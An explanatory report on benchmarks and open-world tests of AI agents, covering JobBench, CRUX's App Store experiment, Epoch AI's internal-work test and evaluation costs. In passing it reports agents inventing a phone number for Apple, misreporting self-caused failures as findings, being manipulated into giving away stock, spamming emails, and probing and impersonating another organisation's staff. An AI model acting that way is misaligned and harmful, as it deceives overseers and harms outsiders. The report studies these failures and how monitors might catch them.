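JobBench, Li and colleagues' benchmark of work that people would like to hand over, has 130 tasks in 35 occupations, half in a main set and half in an easier one. Tasks come with about four files on average, some of which may contradict each other. In GDPval, a technical salesperson's task is to revise a quote using price and freight information. In the JobBench version, the agent assembles a whole bid from a customer's request, a site survey, internal prices, a product catalog and a competitor's quote, and checks the required certifications.

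A language model grades the work against an average of 36 yes-or-no criteria per task. The criteria are grouped into chains of reasoning, and the agent gets credit for a chain only if the work meets every criterion in that chain. An agent that reaches the right figure through a wrong step gets no credit for that chain. The task's score is the weighted share of chains that pass.

Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest score on JobBench's main set, 45.9%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 42.7%. The full run cost $210 with Opus and $44 with GPT-5.5. GPT-5.4 scored 38.9%, compared with 83.0% on GDPval, so a model can score much lower even when the output is ordinary office work. The two percentages measure different things, though, because GDPval compares the agent's work with that of a professional, who might also miss some of JobBench's criteria. Scores were 26 to 31 points higher on JobBench's easier set,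 which has fewer conflicts between sources and requires no web searches.

Unlike RLI, which left out some of the easiest work, JobBench leaves out the hardest. Li and colleagues kept a task only if several agents' attempts, taken together, passed more than 90% of its chains. This removed faulty tasks, but also any that were too difficult for the agents of the time. Low scores therefore mostly reflect inconsistency. Of all the chains, 95% were passed in at least one attempt, but the best agent passed fewer than half in a typical run.

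Li and colleagues checked the automatic grading by comparing two language models as judges, whose average scores differed by at most 0.7 points. The trouble with RLI's automated judge shows that such agreement doesn't guarantee agreement with experts. Disagreement with experts is less likely here, though, because checking a figure in a report is easier than judging a 3D model.

### Work that all three tests omit

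None of the three tests includes supervision, negotiation or work with ongoing responsibility. GDPval excludes tasks that involve communication between people or depend heavily on unwritten knowledge. RLI excludes jobs that require a team or contact with the client, long-term contractor roles, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. JobBench does not cover real-time collaboration or long-term work within an organization.

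These omissions are easy to miss because the tests include occupations where such work is central. In one GDPval task, the agent plays a supervisor at a private investigation firm and combines two investigators' reports into one. The task tests whether the agent can write the supervisor's report, but not whether it would notice that an investigator had done careless work or know how to raise the problem. Similarly, an agent can prepare a quote for medical equipment without dealing with a customer who wants a lower price.

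The longest RLI projects also omit continuing responsibility, because the agent's involvement ends when it submits its work. A freelancer's client might request a change or complain a month later, and an employee usually has to deal with the consequences of earlier decisions. Producing an acceptable floor plan, for example, is not evidence that an agent could manage the renovation.

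## Open-ended work judged by people

In an open-world evaluation, researchers give an agent one or a few long tasks, usually in a real setting, and then closely read the record of what it did. In one such test, an agent published an iPhone app in early 2026 with only one avoidable intervention from a person. In a stricter test, Epoch AI gave agents its own employees' work and no help, and none of them met its standard on any task. The two results are compatible because the first concerns what an agent can do under good conditions, while the second concerns whether an employer could rely on one alone.

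### Five dimensions

Kapoor and colleagues place an evaluation on five dimensions.

| Dimension | Typical benchmark | Open-world evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | A sandbox | Live users, services or platforms |
| Duration | Minutes or hours of human work | Days or weeks of human work, in many dependent steps |
| Number of tasks | Dozens or hundreds | One or a few |
| Human intervention | Only to set up the test | Also during the run, for obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested |
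| Method of judgment | One average score | Close reading of the agent's logs |

No single dimension determines whether an evaluation counts as open-world. Kapoor and colleagues include Anthropic's C compiler project, for example, even though it was sandboxed, because it matches the right-hand column in the other four rows. The grading method can also affect where the same tasks fall. GDPval resembles an open-world evaluation when experts grade it, but works more like an ordinary benchmark when language models do.

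The dimensions tend to go together for practical reasons. Long tasks are expensive, so researchers can afford only a few of them. An average over three tasks means little, so it matters more to read what happened in each. An agent on a live platform will run into login checks and outages that a sandbox doesn't have, so someone has to be ready to step in.

### An agent publishes an app

Kapoor and 16 other researchers run CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), a project for carrying out such evaluations regularly. In its first experiment, an agent had to build an iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The researchers asked for a simple app because they were less interested in the coding than in everything that comes after it:

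1. Set up the digital certificates that show Apple who made the app.
2. Prepare screenshots and a description for the store.
3. Write a privacy policy and publish it on a public web page.
4. Fill in Apple's compliance questionnaires.
5. Submit the app, follow its progress through review and answer any objections.

Apple requires a person to open the developer account and start the public release. The agent had to do the rest. It was Claude Opus 4.6 running in OpenClaw, a scaffold that supports long-running tasks and web browsing, and it had a virtual Mac, an email account and accounts with Apple and GitHub. The researchers spent about eight hours setting this up. They also did two dry runs, which stopped before submission, to find faults in the setup.

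In the real run, the agent took about 45 minutes to build a breathing-exercise app, publish the privacy policy, complete the forms and submit the app to Apple, which approved it ten days later. Most of those ten days were spent waiting, so the experiment is better evidence that agents can handle real-world paperwork than that they can sustain difficult work for days.

People intervened five times. Kapoor and colleagues attribute four of the interventions to Apple's rules or to infrastructure. For example, Apple prevents software from operating its two-factor authentication windows, and OpenClaw crashed once. The fifth was the agent's fault. It could no longer find the login details the researchers had given it, so it asked for help. It then found a stored access key and used it to keep checking the app's status without logging in. The researchers describe the lapse as a failure to keep track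 of information over a long task, since the agent could use the credentials once it had found them.

The agent's other error prompted no intervention because nobody noticed it at the time. Apple asked for a phone number on its review form, and the agent made one up, using a number reserved for fiction. Apple approved the app, and the researchers found the error only when they read the logs. They had told the agent they would judge it on how much avoidable help it needed, which may have encouraged it to invent a number instead of asking for one.

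The run cost about $1,000. Development and submission cost $25, and the agent spent the remaining $975 or so checking whether Apple had finished its review. Partway through the wait, it began, unprompted, to hand the checks to subagents (separate model runs that it could start itself) and to keep shorter notes. This cut the cost from $35 an hour to $3. At the original rate, ten days of checking would have cost $8,400.

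The app works, but its sound switch does nothing and its screenshot in the store has formatting errors. Apple's approval therefore shows that the agent got through the process, but is weak evidence of the app's quality. Apple raised no objections, so the experiment didn't test how the agent would have responded to a rejection.

### How benchmarks can understate ability

A benchmark that allowed no help would have recorded this run as a failure, because no agent could have got past Apple's authentication windows alone. The benchmark's creators could have avoided the problem by building an imitation App Store, but then they would have learned less about the real one. In a single run, a person can deal with the obstacle and let the agent continue, but Kapoor and colleagues point out that this is impractical across hundreds of tasks each time someone runs a benchmark.

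Benchmarks also limit how much an agent can spend. A benchmark of 200 tasks at $1,000 each would cost $200,000 to run once with one model. If each task cost roughly $20,000, as Anthropic's C compiler did, the total would be $4 million. Creators of large benchmarks therefore have to choose cheaper tasks or stop agents early. Stopping early can hide what an agent is able to do. For example, Opus 4.6 completed far more of the Odysseys web tasks, discussed earlier, with a higher step limit.

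A third reason is that benchmarks usually report average performance, while an open-world evaluation looks for the best an agent can do. If an agent succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

**pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>**

An agent that succeeds 10% of the time has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and a 96% chance in thirty. τ-bench's pass^k, by contrast, requires every attempt to succeed. Repeated attempts are most useful when someone can recognize a success quickly, and they help much less when an expert has to spend a day examining each result.

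Kapoor and colleagues care about best-case performance because it can provide early warning. A task that an agent can do today only with a large budget and some help may soon be cheap and common. They told Apple about their result four weeks before publishing it, since app stores might soon receive large numbers of apps from agents. Someone who wanted to flood the store with spam could reuse the same setup for each new app and might not mind stepping in five times, but this would be a serious problem for a company that wanted to leave the agent unattended. A benchmark would have given this run a low score, which would understate the risk of spam but fairly reflect how well the agent works unattended.

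According to the same paper, benchmarks can also overstate ability, partly because precisely specified tasks are easy to train on. The invented phone number is a small example of a different kind of overstatement, because a grader that checked only whether the app was in the store would have given the agent full marks.

### Research projects and a shop

Agents have looked weaker in later open-world tests. In July 2026, CRUX published an experiment on whether agents can do AI research. The agents could handle the engineering but struggled with other critical parts of a research project. The researchers found five kinds of failure in the logs, including giving up before using the full budget and not returning to ideas the agents had set aside. The same failures appeared in a check with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra in a different scaffold, Codex, so they probably weren't specific to one setup. The result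 fits METR's finding that models improved faster on software tasks with an exact test of success than on designing evaluations.

Unlike the app and the research project, an AI-run shop tests how an agent handles continuing responsibility towards people who may be dishonest. Anthropic and Andon Labs began the experiment in June 2025 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which managed the stock, set prices and dealt with customers at a small automated store in Anthropic's office. According to Kapoor and colleagues, the agent lost nearly all its revenue through poor planning, hallucination and excessive discounts. Anthropic's follow-up did better, with a reported profit each week. But *Wall Street Journal* staff, invited to look for weaknesses, manipulated the agent into giving everything away.

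The later shopkeeper's main weakness appeared only when people set out to exploit it, so an average over ordinary weeks would have made it look competent. A simulated customer with a fixed script might never have tried to exploit it. The models are now old, so the shop is better evidence about what such tests can uncover than about how current agents behave. Andon Labs has since given another Claude agent a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and asked it to make a profit and hire human employees.

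### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI's test also uses people as judges, but agents get no help during the run. It grew out of an experiment in February 2026, in which the Epoch researcher Anson Ho tried to get agents to do three demanding tasks from Ho's job, and they failed all three.

Epoch then built a larger test from its staff's regular work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October round, which had 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and the design of research projects. Each of six models was given its own workspace and Google account, about as much context as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task.

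The graders used a rubric listing what Epoch would expect from an employee's work. A model's score is the share of items its work met, and 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the October round with an average of 65% each.

In November, Hong tested six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Astra averaged 65%, the same as its predecessor, while Fable averaged 82%. If the tasks and rubrics were the same in both rounds, Fable removed about half of its predecessor's shortfall and Astra made no overall progress. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center.

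That complete failure partly results from how Epoch chose the tasks. Hong and colleagues had already removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that agents have mastered, agents will always appear to fail at everything, even as they take over more of the organization's work. Counting the removed tasks too would measure progress better.

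A score of 65% also doesn't mean that an agent did 65% of the work. Hong and colleagues point out that models may meet the easier items and miss the harder ones. For example, the models were better at suggesting promising research directions than at turning them into experiments someone could run. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reader who trusted the report would have been misled, which can be worse than having no report.

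Other mistakes are easier to see and fix. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart when asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, even though it had many examples to follow. A designer might correct that in a few minutes or prefer to start again. The rubric score doesn't distinguish between these cases, so an employer can't use it to estimate how much time the agent would save.

Models did better on well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgment. Hong found that in research tasks they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This preference is a good reason to have people grade the work, especially as OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval may have had a similar one.

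The difference between the two leading models is harder to interpret. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly level on Epoch's Capabilities Index, but they were 17 points apart on Epoch's own work. The index may not measure something that matters in this kind of job. But in a simple average of 11 tasks, one task on which one model scored 100% and the other 0% would account for nine points of the gap. Luck could also have contributed, because each model had only one attempt at each task in October. The result is good evidence that neither model could replace Epoch's staff, but weaker evidence that one would be much more useful than the other.

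All the tasks also come from one research organization, with its own style and standards. They cover more of an actual job than most benchmarks do, but they can't represent office work in general.

### What a handful of runs can establish

A single run is a very small sample. An agent that succeeds only 20% of the time could still have published the app on its first attempt, so the result doesn't show that agents can do this reliably. Kapoor and colleagues accept this, but argue that one success is enough to show that something is possible. They recommend that researchers also report success rates over many attempts, or per dollar spent, when they can afford to. Their argument is a good defense of the app experiment as a warning to Apple, but it would not support a forecast that most developers will soon hand their submissions to agents.

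A single failure is even harder to interpret, because the agent may have lacked the ability or may have had bad luck, a poor scaffold or too small a budget. CRUX reduced this problem in its research experiment by using a second model and scaffold, since the same failures are less likely to recur by chance.

Small samples also make agents hard to compare, because two runs by the same agent can differ more than runs by two different agents. Later runs may also take place under different conditions, since Apple may revise its forms and an agent with web access might read about the first experiment and copy what worked. Kapoor and colleagues reply that open-world evaluations are for finding out what agents can do, not for ranking them, and that standardization is part of what makes benchmarks unrealistic. Progress is still hard to measure, however. If an agent published an app more cheaply next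 year, it would be unclear how much of the improvement came from a better model. Epoch's test is easier to repeat because it has fixed tasks and a rubric, although it still depends on people applying the rubric consistently.

When a person helps an agent, it can be unclear who deserves credit for the result. In the app experiment, the researchers counted the OpenClaw crash as an infrastructure failure, which they acknowledge was a judgment call. Someone evaluating the complete product, including the scaffold, could fairly count the crash against it. The researchers' remedy is to record when, why and how a person stepped in, so that readers can apply a stricter rule. They found that most earlier open-world evaluations did not show this reasoning.

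Selective publication is harder to address. Many accounts of open-world evaluations come only from the people who ran them, who sometimes work for the company that made the model. As with the success stories in launch announcements, readers may not know how many other attempts failed. Kapoor and colleagues recommend stating in advance what ability a test is meant to measure, and publishing the costs and complete logs afterwards. They released the logs of the app experiment. Outsiders can use logs to check a reported run, but not to find out whether other runs went unreported.

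A regular schedule would help with that if the organizers also publish their failures. CRUX planned a new experiment every one to two months, according to Princeton's *Arvind Narayanan introduces CRUX, a platform to evaluate frontier AI capabilities* (2026). CRUX published the research experiment even though the agents fell short, which is encouraging.

Even with complete logs, reviewers may miss the important parts, because the record of a long run can reach hundreds of millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), far more than a person can read. Reading the record afterwards also can't prevent harm to outsiders, which is a greater risk on the live internet than in a sandbox. In AI Village, a project that gives groups of agents open-ended goals such as raising money for charity, agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes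 three incidents in October 2026 in which agents in another organization's evaluation probed Epoch's website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff, though they did not gain access to private data. Kapoor and colleagues recommend having a second agent watch the first as it works and flag anything unusual. Such a monitor might have caught the invented phone number before the agent sent it to Apple.

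## Why short, checkable tasks are tested most

A program can grade a bug fix in seconds, but a person has to read the record of a ten-day run like the CRUX app experiment. This difference in grading effort is probably the main reason most agent tests are short and have exact answers. It explains less well why so many of them are about software, since programs can also check some work in other fields. The focus on software probably also comes from developers training models on the same kinds of task, customers using agents heavily for coding, and some evaluators choosing software because of its role in AI research.

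### What each attempt costs

For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000 in computing, or $1.84 each. The same number of attempts would cost about $21.7 million at $1,000 each, which is roughly the cost of the CRUX app.

Evaluators could run fewer attempts, but the scores would then be less precise. If an agent's true success rate is *p* and it attempts each of *n* randomly chosen tasks once, the standard error of its score (the typical size of the error due to chance) is:

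**Standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)**

The table applies this to an agent with a true success rate of 50%.

| Number of tasks | Standard error | Range that contains 95% of scores | Cost at $1.84 each | Cost at $1,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 points | 19–81% | $18 | $10,000 |
| 100 | 5 points | 40–60% | $184 | $100,000 |
| 500 | 2 points | 46–54% | $920 | $500,000 |

Comparing two agents is even harder. With ten tasks each, two equally good agents could easily score 20 points apart. Partial credit helps because scoring each requirement of a long task gives more information than a single pass or fail. But one early mistake can make an agent fail several requirements at once, so a task with 27 requirements gives evaluators much less information than 27 separate tasks would.

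Even short tasks can strain a university's budget. The average cost of running a benchmark once ranged from $13 for ScienceAgentBench, which covers data analysis, to more than $450 for Online Mind2Web. The researchers didn't run Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because they expected doing so to cost about $20,000.

Staff time also affects which tasks are tested. Before the researchers built shared software for the leaderboard, setting up one benchmark could take a person a week. They had identified five main fields in which people develop and use agents, but they left out cybersecurity because its benchmarks were difficult to connect to their software. Evaluators can overcome such difficulties if they have enough money and a strong enough reason. Developers evidently found the effort worthwhile for cybersecurity, which accounts for 7 of the 38 agent tests in the two autumn launch tables.

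Unlike expert grading, computing also gets cheaper. The price of OpenAI's o3 fell by 80% after its release, but an expert still needs more than an hour to compare one GDPval submission with a professional's work. At an assumed $100 an hour, grading 21,730 submissions this way would cost about $2.2 million, more than 50 times the leaderboard's computing bill.

### Ready-made checks

Coding tasks avoid most of these difficulties. Many repositories already come with tests, and evaluators can reset a repository after every attempt. Benchmark developers can usually program, so they can write and check coding tasks without hiring experts.

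*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that coding was a rare case in which agents got fast, automatic feedback. The study drew on interviews with 20 teams with agents in production or pilot use, and a survey of people working on 86 such systems. A team whose agent prepares requests for insurance approval learns of mistakes only later, through financial losses or delays for patients. Some teams in regulated fields had no public data to use and spent months collecting and labeling their own. A team that built voice agents couldn't use a standard benchmark because each client had different tools and needed different local dialogue.

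Fifteen of the 20 teams used no benchmark and relied instead on methods such as user feedback and comparisons between versions. In the survey, 74% of systems depended on people to check the agent's work, although only 31 respondents answered that question.

The best evidence that ease of checking affects which tasks are tested comes from comparing kinds of software tasks, since benchmark authors have much the same expertise in all of them. New features and bug fixes are far more common in SWE-Bench Pro than in the JetBrains sessions described earlier, where developers often asked for things that a test suite can't grade, such as an explanation of the code. A preference for checkable tasks would produce this gap, which can't be explained by a preference for software over other fields.

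In the Remote Labor Index, convenience worked against coding, because evaluators couldn't judge back-end programming in a web browser.

Software gets much more attention than other checkable work. Convenience doesn't explain this, because a program can compare a spreadsheet with a reference solution, or a company's growth rate with the correct figure, about as easily as it can test a bug fix. Nor does it explain why function calling, one of the easiest abilities to test, is missing from both launch tables. Developers probably dropped it because a test is of little use once all the leading models do well on it.

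### Tasks that serve for both testing and training

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the successful strategies more likely. This requires a task, an environment and a grader, which are also the main parts of a benchmark. In their paper on open-world evaluations, Kapoor and colleagues therefore argue that any task precise enough for a benchmark is precise enough to train on. They point out that Harbor, a leading platform for running agent evaluations, is also a training platform. Even if developers never train on the test tasks, they may train on very similar ones.

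Barber and Denain, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, gathered information from 18 people at AI developers and at companies that build training environments. Developers build some environments themselves and buy others from specialized startups and older data suppliers such as Surge and Mercor. Some also work with software companies that know their own products best. An employee of one startup estimated that customers asked for environments for training 10 to 20 times as often as for benchmarking. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year.

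Mathematics and coding tasks came first and remain the most plentiful. A typical task costs between $200 and $2,000 to create, and the computing for a model's attempts at it during training may cost about $2,400. One founder said that developers favor work that is valuable and easy to quantify.

Training also favors tasks that a model can already do occasionally, because if every attempt fails, there is no success to reinforce. Several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A model that succeeds 2% of the time has a 73% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts. If it succeeds only 0.1% of the time, as it might on a very difficult project, the chance falls to 6%. Long tasks are also expensive to train on, for much the same reason that they are expensive to test. At $1,000 per attempt, 64 attempts would cost $64,000, compared with $118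 at the leaderboard's average price.

However, the range of training tasks is growing. Barber and Denain's interviewees described rising demand for longer tasks and for office workflows, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. A copy of a simple website costs around $20,000, and one interviewee estimated about $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product such as Slack. SemiAnalysis describes environments that combine a copy of Slack with a browser and a code editor, so that a simulated colleague can request a change while the model is working.

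Some published tests have moved in the same direction. Both autumn launch tables include AutomationBench, a test of business workflows. The same task can also be used for both training and testing. Prime Intellect, which hosts a public collection of training environments, has offered bounties for environments based on well-known benchmarks and on the NanoGPT speedrun. METR gave the speedrun heavy weight in its judgment of Claude Mythos 5.2, though the bounty isn't evidence that Anthropic trained Mythos on it.

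Training can explain why tests and progress are concentrated in the same places, but it probably didn't start the imbalance. The best-known benchmarks came before the current wave of training on checkable tasks, which began with OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024. WebArena, Mind2Web and SWE-bench date from 2023, and the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard was online by March 2024. Testing may have influenced training more than the reverse at first, since Wang and colleagues describe benchmarks as a main influence on which tasks developers train agents to do.

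### How much agent use is coding

If people mostly used agents for coding, heavy testing of coding would suit present users well. The share of use that goes to coding differs greatly among Anthropic's published studies, depending on what they count. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through Anthropic's API, the interface that lets other software use Claude. Anthropic's March Economic Index report (2026) counts conversations on its website, while the June edition (2026) counts what people got from its chat products and from Cowork, its agent for office work.

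| What Anthropic counted | Kind of work | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls through the API | Software engineering | Nearly 50% |
| Conversations on the website | Computing and mathematical tasks | 35% |
| Outputs from chat and Cowork | Code and technical work | About 17% |

Counting tool calls overstates coding's share of jobs, as Anthropic acknowledges, because a coding agent may edit and test the same files many times. If the average coding job required five times as many calls as other jobs, coding could make up half of all calls but only a sixth of jobs. The figures for conversations and outputs understate coding's share because they leave out Claude Code, where much coding has moved from the website.

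All three shares are far above computing's 3.4% share of US jobs and closer to its share of the benchmark tasks in Wang and colleagues' sample, which was 25% or 45% depending on the counting method. So coding isn't clearly overtested compared with current use of Claude. But Claude's users may not be typical, and the mix of people using agents is changing. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports that developers were still the largest group using its agent Codex in June. Other knowledge workers made up about 20% of users, but their number was growing more than three times as fast.

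Pan and colleagues found a more even spread among organizations that build agents. Respondents placed 48% of the deployed systems in technology, 44% in finance and banking, and 42% in corporate services, with some systems in more than one group. If testing followed deployment, finance would be tested nearly as much as technology. However, the survey counts a system with a hundred users the same as one with a million, and Pan and colleagues recruited many respondents through their own networks and AI events.

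### How long agents work alone

Short tests also seem to fit how people used agents in 2025. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 68% of deployed agents took at most 10 steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. Anthropic found that a typical Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds before the agent finished, asked a question or was interrupted. However, the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to more than 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

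But a job can last much longer than the time between interventions. A programmer may spend a week on a project in hundreds of short turns, and the agent has to work with everything decided earlier. A test of one short turn measures only part of what the agent has to do.

People are also giving agents larger tasks. In *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), Johnston, Holtz and colleagues estimated how long a skilled person would need for the tasks people gave Codex. The share of individual users who submitted at least one task of more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026, though that share could still be small and the agent may not have completed those tasks. Anthropic studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and estimated, based on freelance job postings, that the value of a typical task rose by about 25% over seven months. Tests meant to reflect how these people use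 agents need to include longer tasks too.

### Why use may follow ability

Usage data would do little to justify the present mix of tests if people mainly use agents for work that developers have already trained and tested them to do. Pan and colleagues found direct evidence of this for task length. The teams they studied struggled most with reliability and deliberately limited what agents could do alone. Sixteen of the 20 teams had their agents follow a sequence of tasks people had set in advance. Research prototypes took substantially more steps than deployed agents, which suggests that developers would allow longer runs if they trusted the results.

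Anthropic's employees gave Claude Code more independence as it improved. Between August and December 2025, its success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But Anthropic argues that models could already work more independently than users let them, so the short turns in its data don't show what the models can do.

The evidence on fields of work is weaker. In the survey for Anthropic's June report, managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions. Many respondents named judgment and management as abilities that AI lacks, so managers may be avoiding Claude for work it does badly. But much of a manager's work takes place in meetings and private conversations, so managers might rarely use Claude for it even if Claude were excellent at management.

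Research scientists show a similar pattern. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026), data analysis made up 48.1% of researchers' Claude Code sessions but an estimated 27.6% of their working time. The scientists considered coming up with ideas and gathering data more important to their results than analysis. Perhaps they use Claude most where it works best, but they may also enjoy having ideas themselves, and an agent can't collect physical samples.

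Customers' use of coding agents also can't have started the imbalance. When SWE-bench appeared in 2023, the best model solved about 2% of its tasks, and OpenAI didn't release Codex until April 2025. Researchers may, however, have expected future demand for coding agents.

### Software's role in AI research

Some evaluators would test agents heavily on software work even if it were harder to check and had few customers. METR, for example, chose it because of the risks of automating AI research. Kapoor and colleagues also planned to include AI research in later CRUX experiments.

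AI developers have a more immediate reason, because they use these agents in their own work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. By mid-August, OpenAI's research teams used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. An agent's hour may produce much more or much less than a person's, so these ratios don't measure how much of the research agents do. But even a small improvement in the agents' coding could save these companies a lot of time.

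This priority explains METR's choice of tasks well. Concern about misuse gives evaluators a similar reason to test cybersecurity, even though the tests are hard to set up. Neither concern explains the early tests of online shopping or customer service. An interest in AI research also doesn't explain why evaluators tested programming so much more than choosing research questions or judging evidence, which are just as important to research. A better explanation is that programming is easier to check. METR's priorities probably determined which field it tested, while cost and the need for automatic scoring limited which parts of that field it could cover.

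### Evidence that could separate the explanations

The causes reinforce each other. Tasks that are easy to check are also easier to train on, and training makes agents better at them. Customers then use agents for these tasks more, which gives developers another reason to test them. Researchers can't separate these effects by counting benchmarks at one moment, but they could with records of how testing, training and use change over time.

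When a model improves greatly in one field, its developer can test whether customers then use it more for that work. Claude Fable 5.2, for instance, more than doubled its predecessor's score on the Remote Labor Index. Anthropic could compare how much design and video work customers gave Claude before and after the release, with those who stayed on the older model as a comparison group. If use rose soon after customers switched, poor performance probably caused the earlier low use. If it hardly changed, customers may not have wanted such help, or may not yet have discovered the improvement. A few months of data would help to distinguish those possibilities.

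Developers could also help by publishing how often users in each field abandon a task or redo it themselves. Researchers could then identify work that people want agents to do but that agents still do badly. The survey behind JobBench asked workers what they would like to hand over, so it measures this kind of demand without depending on current use.

Finding out whether training leads testing or follows it would require developers to disclose what they spend on training environments, by field and date. If spending on legal tasks, for example, regularly rose before new legal benchmarks appeared, it would be more likely that training influences testing than the reverse. If the benchmarks came first, developers may have been training models to do well on them.

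Language-model judges offer a way to test the cost explanation, because they make reports and other written work cheaper to grade. If cost is the main obstacle, tests should spread fastest in fields where these judges agree with experts and remain rare in fields such as 3D design, where the Center for AI Safety's judge passed more than twice as many projects as human graders did. If demand matters more, tests should spread to whatever work customers value, even where evaluators still have to pay experts to grade it.

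Wang and colleagues' count and the launch tables cover only published tests. Developers may also run long evaluations that they keep private because the tasks contain confidential work or the results would help competitors. If so, the imbalance toward short tasks would be larger in published tests than in all the tests developers run, and developers' reasons for not publishing would explain part of the published imbalance.

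## Whether short-task scores predict long, open-ended work

Narrow testing would do little harm if the abilities that researchers test most predicted the ones they rarely test. Short-task scores predict fairly well which models will do better on long tasks that a program can check, but they poorly predict how often an agent will succeed on those tasks. It is much less certain that they predict performance on open-ended work, because few studies have tested this.

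### Scores on different benchmarks rise together

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI measured this with rank correlation, which is 1 if two benchmarks rank models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A model's rank in mathematics therefore predicts its rank on a coding test almost as well as its rank on another coding test does.

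These figures probably overstate how useful one benchmark is for choosing among current models. Some of the results go back to GPT-2 XL from 2019, and models released years apart rank in the same order on almost any test. Some pairs of benchmarks share only a handful of models. Epoch's categories were mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", so the analysis doesn't separate out long or open-ended work.

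Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. This factor accounted for about half of the variance, and all its large weights were positive. A second, much weaker factor was higher for models that did well on agent benchmarks such as OSWorld relative to vision tests and very hard mathematics. Claude models scored highest on it and OpenAI's models lowest, so skill at agent tasks seems to have varied partly independently of the first factor. Epoch had to estimate many missing scores from those of similar models, which may have made the benchmarks look more closely correlated than they are.

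Other analyses differ on the number of factors. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) also found strong positive correlations among 14 benchmarks across 39 models. But the *ADELE technical blog* contrasts one study that found a single factor with another that found three, and argues that the number depends on the range of tests included. A factor for long, open-ended work can't appear in data that contain almost no such work.

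Epoch describes two possible explanations for the correlations. Models may have one underlying ability that improves everything at once, or developers may train each popular skill separately and improve them all in every release. Coverage bias would be small in the first case, but in the second, an ability that nobody tests or trains could lag far behind.

Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (August 2026) treats the question as open. Models have improved at puzzles from an undisclosed game that developers probably didn't train them on, and they do nearly as well on MirrorCode in rare programming languages as in common ones. Both results are evidence for a general ability. But developers spend heavily on training data for one field after another, which would be less necessary if skills carried over easily.

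### A correct ranking can come with a wrong success rate

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, which uses freelance projects, rank successive OpenAI models in the same order. But GPT-5.4 scored 83% on GDPval, while its successor scored 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index. Someone using GDPval scores to predict performance on the freelance projects could therefore have ranked the models correctly but overestimated the success rate by more than 70 points.

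A combined index doesn't solve this problem. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index draws on 41 benchmarks, and Epoch can convert a model's index value into an expected score on any of them. The conversion uses a curve fitted to earlier results on that same benchmark, so someone has to run several models on a new kind of task before Epoch can predict scores on it.

Broad scores can be informative once such results exist. According to notes on Epoch's paper *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper's capability score explained about 75% of the variance in METR's time horizons, versus a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. This is fairly direct evidence that general scores track performance on longer software tasks, although it comes from a small number of models released over several years.

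### How small errors compound

The simplest argument against prediction is arithmetic. Suppose that each action carries an independent chance *e* of an error that the agent can't repair. The chance of completing *n* actions is then:

**Success = (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>**

The table uses 30 and 318 actions, roughly the averages for Claude Opus 4.7 on the two versions of OSWorld.

| Chance of a fatal error per action | Success after 30 actions | Success after 318 actions |
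|---|---|---|
| 1% | 74% | 4% |
| 0.5% | 86% | 20% |
| 0.2% | 94% | 53% |
| 0.1% | 97% | 73% |

An agent that succeeds on three-quarters of the short tasks would almost always fail the long ones. By the same arithmetic, short-task scores can also understate progress on long tasks. When the error rate falls from 0.2% to 0.1%, the short-task score rises by 3 points but the long-task score rises by 20. A short benchmark with 100 tasks has a standard error of about 2 points in this range, so it could easily miss this improvement.

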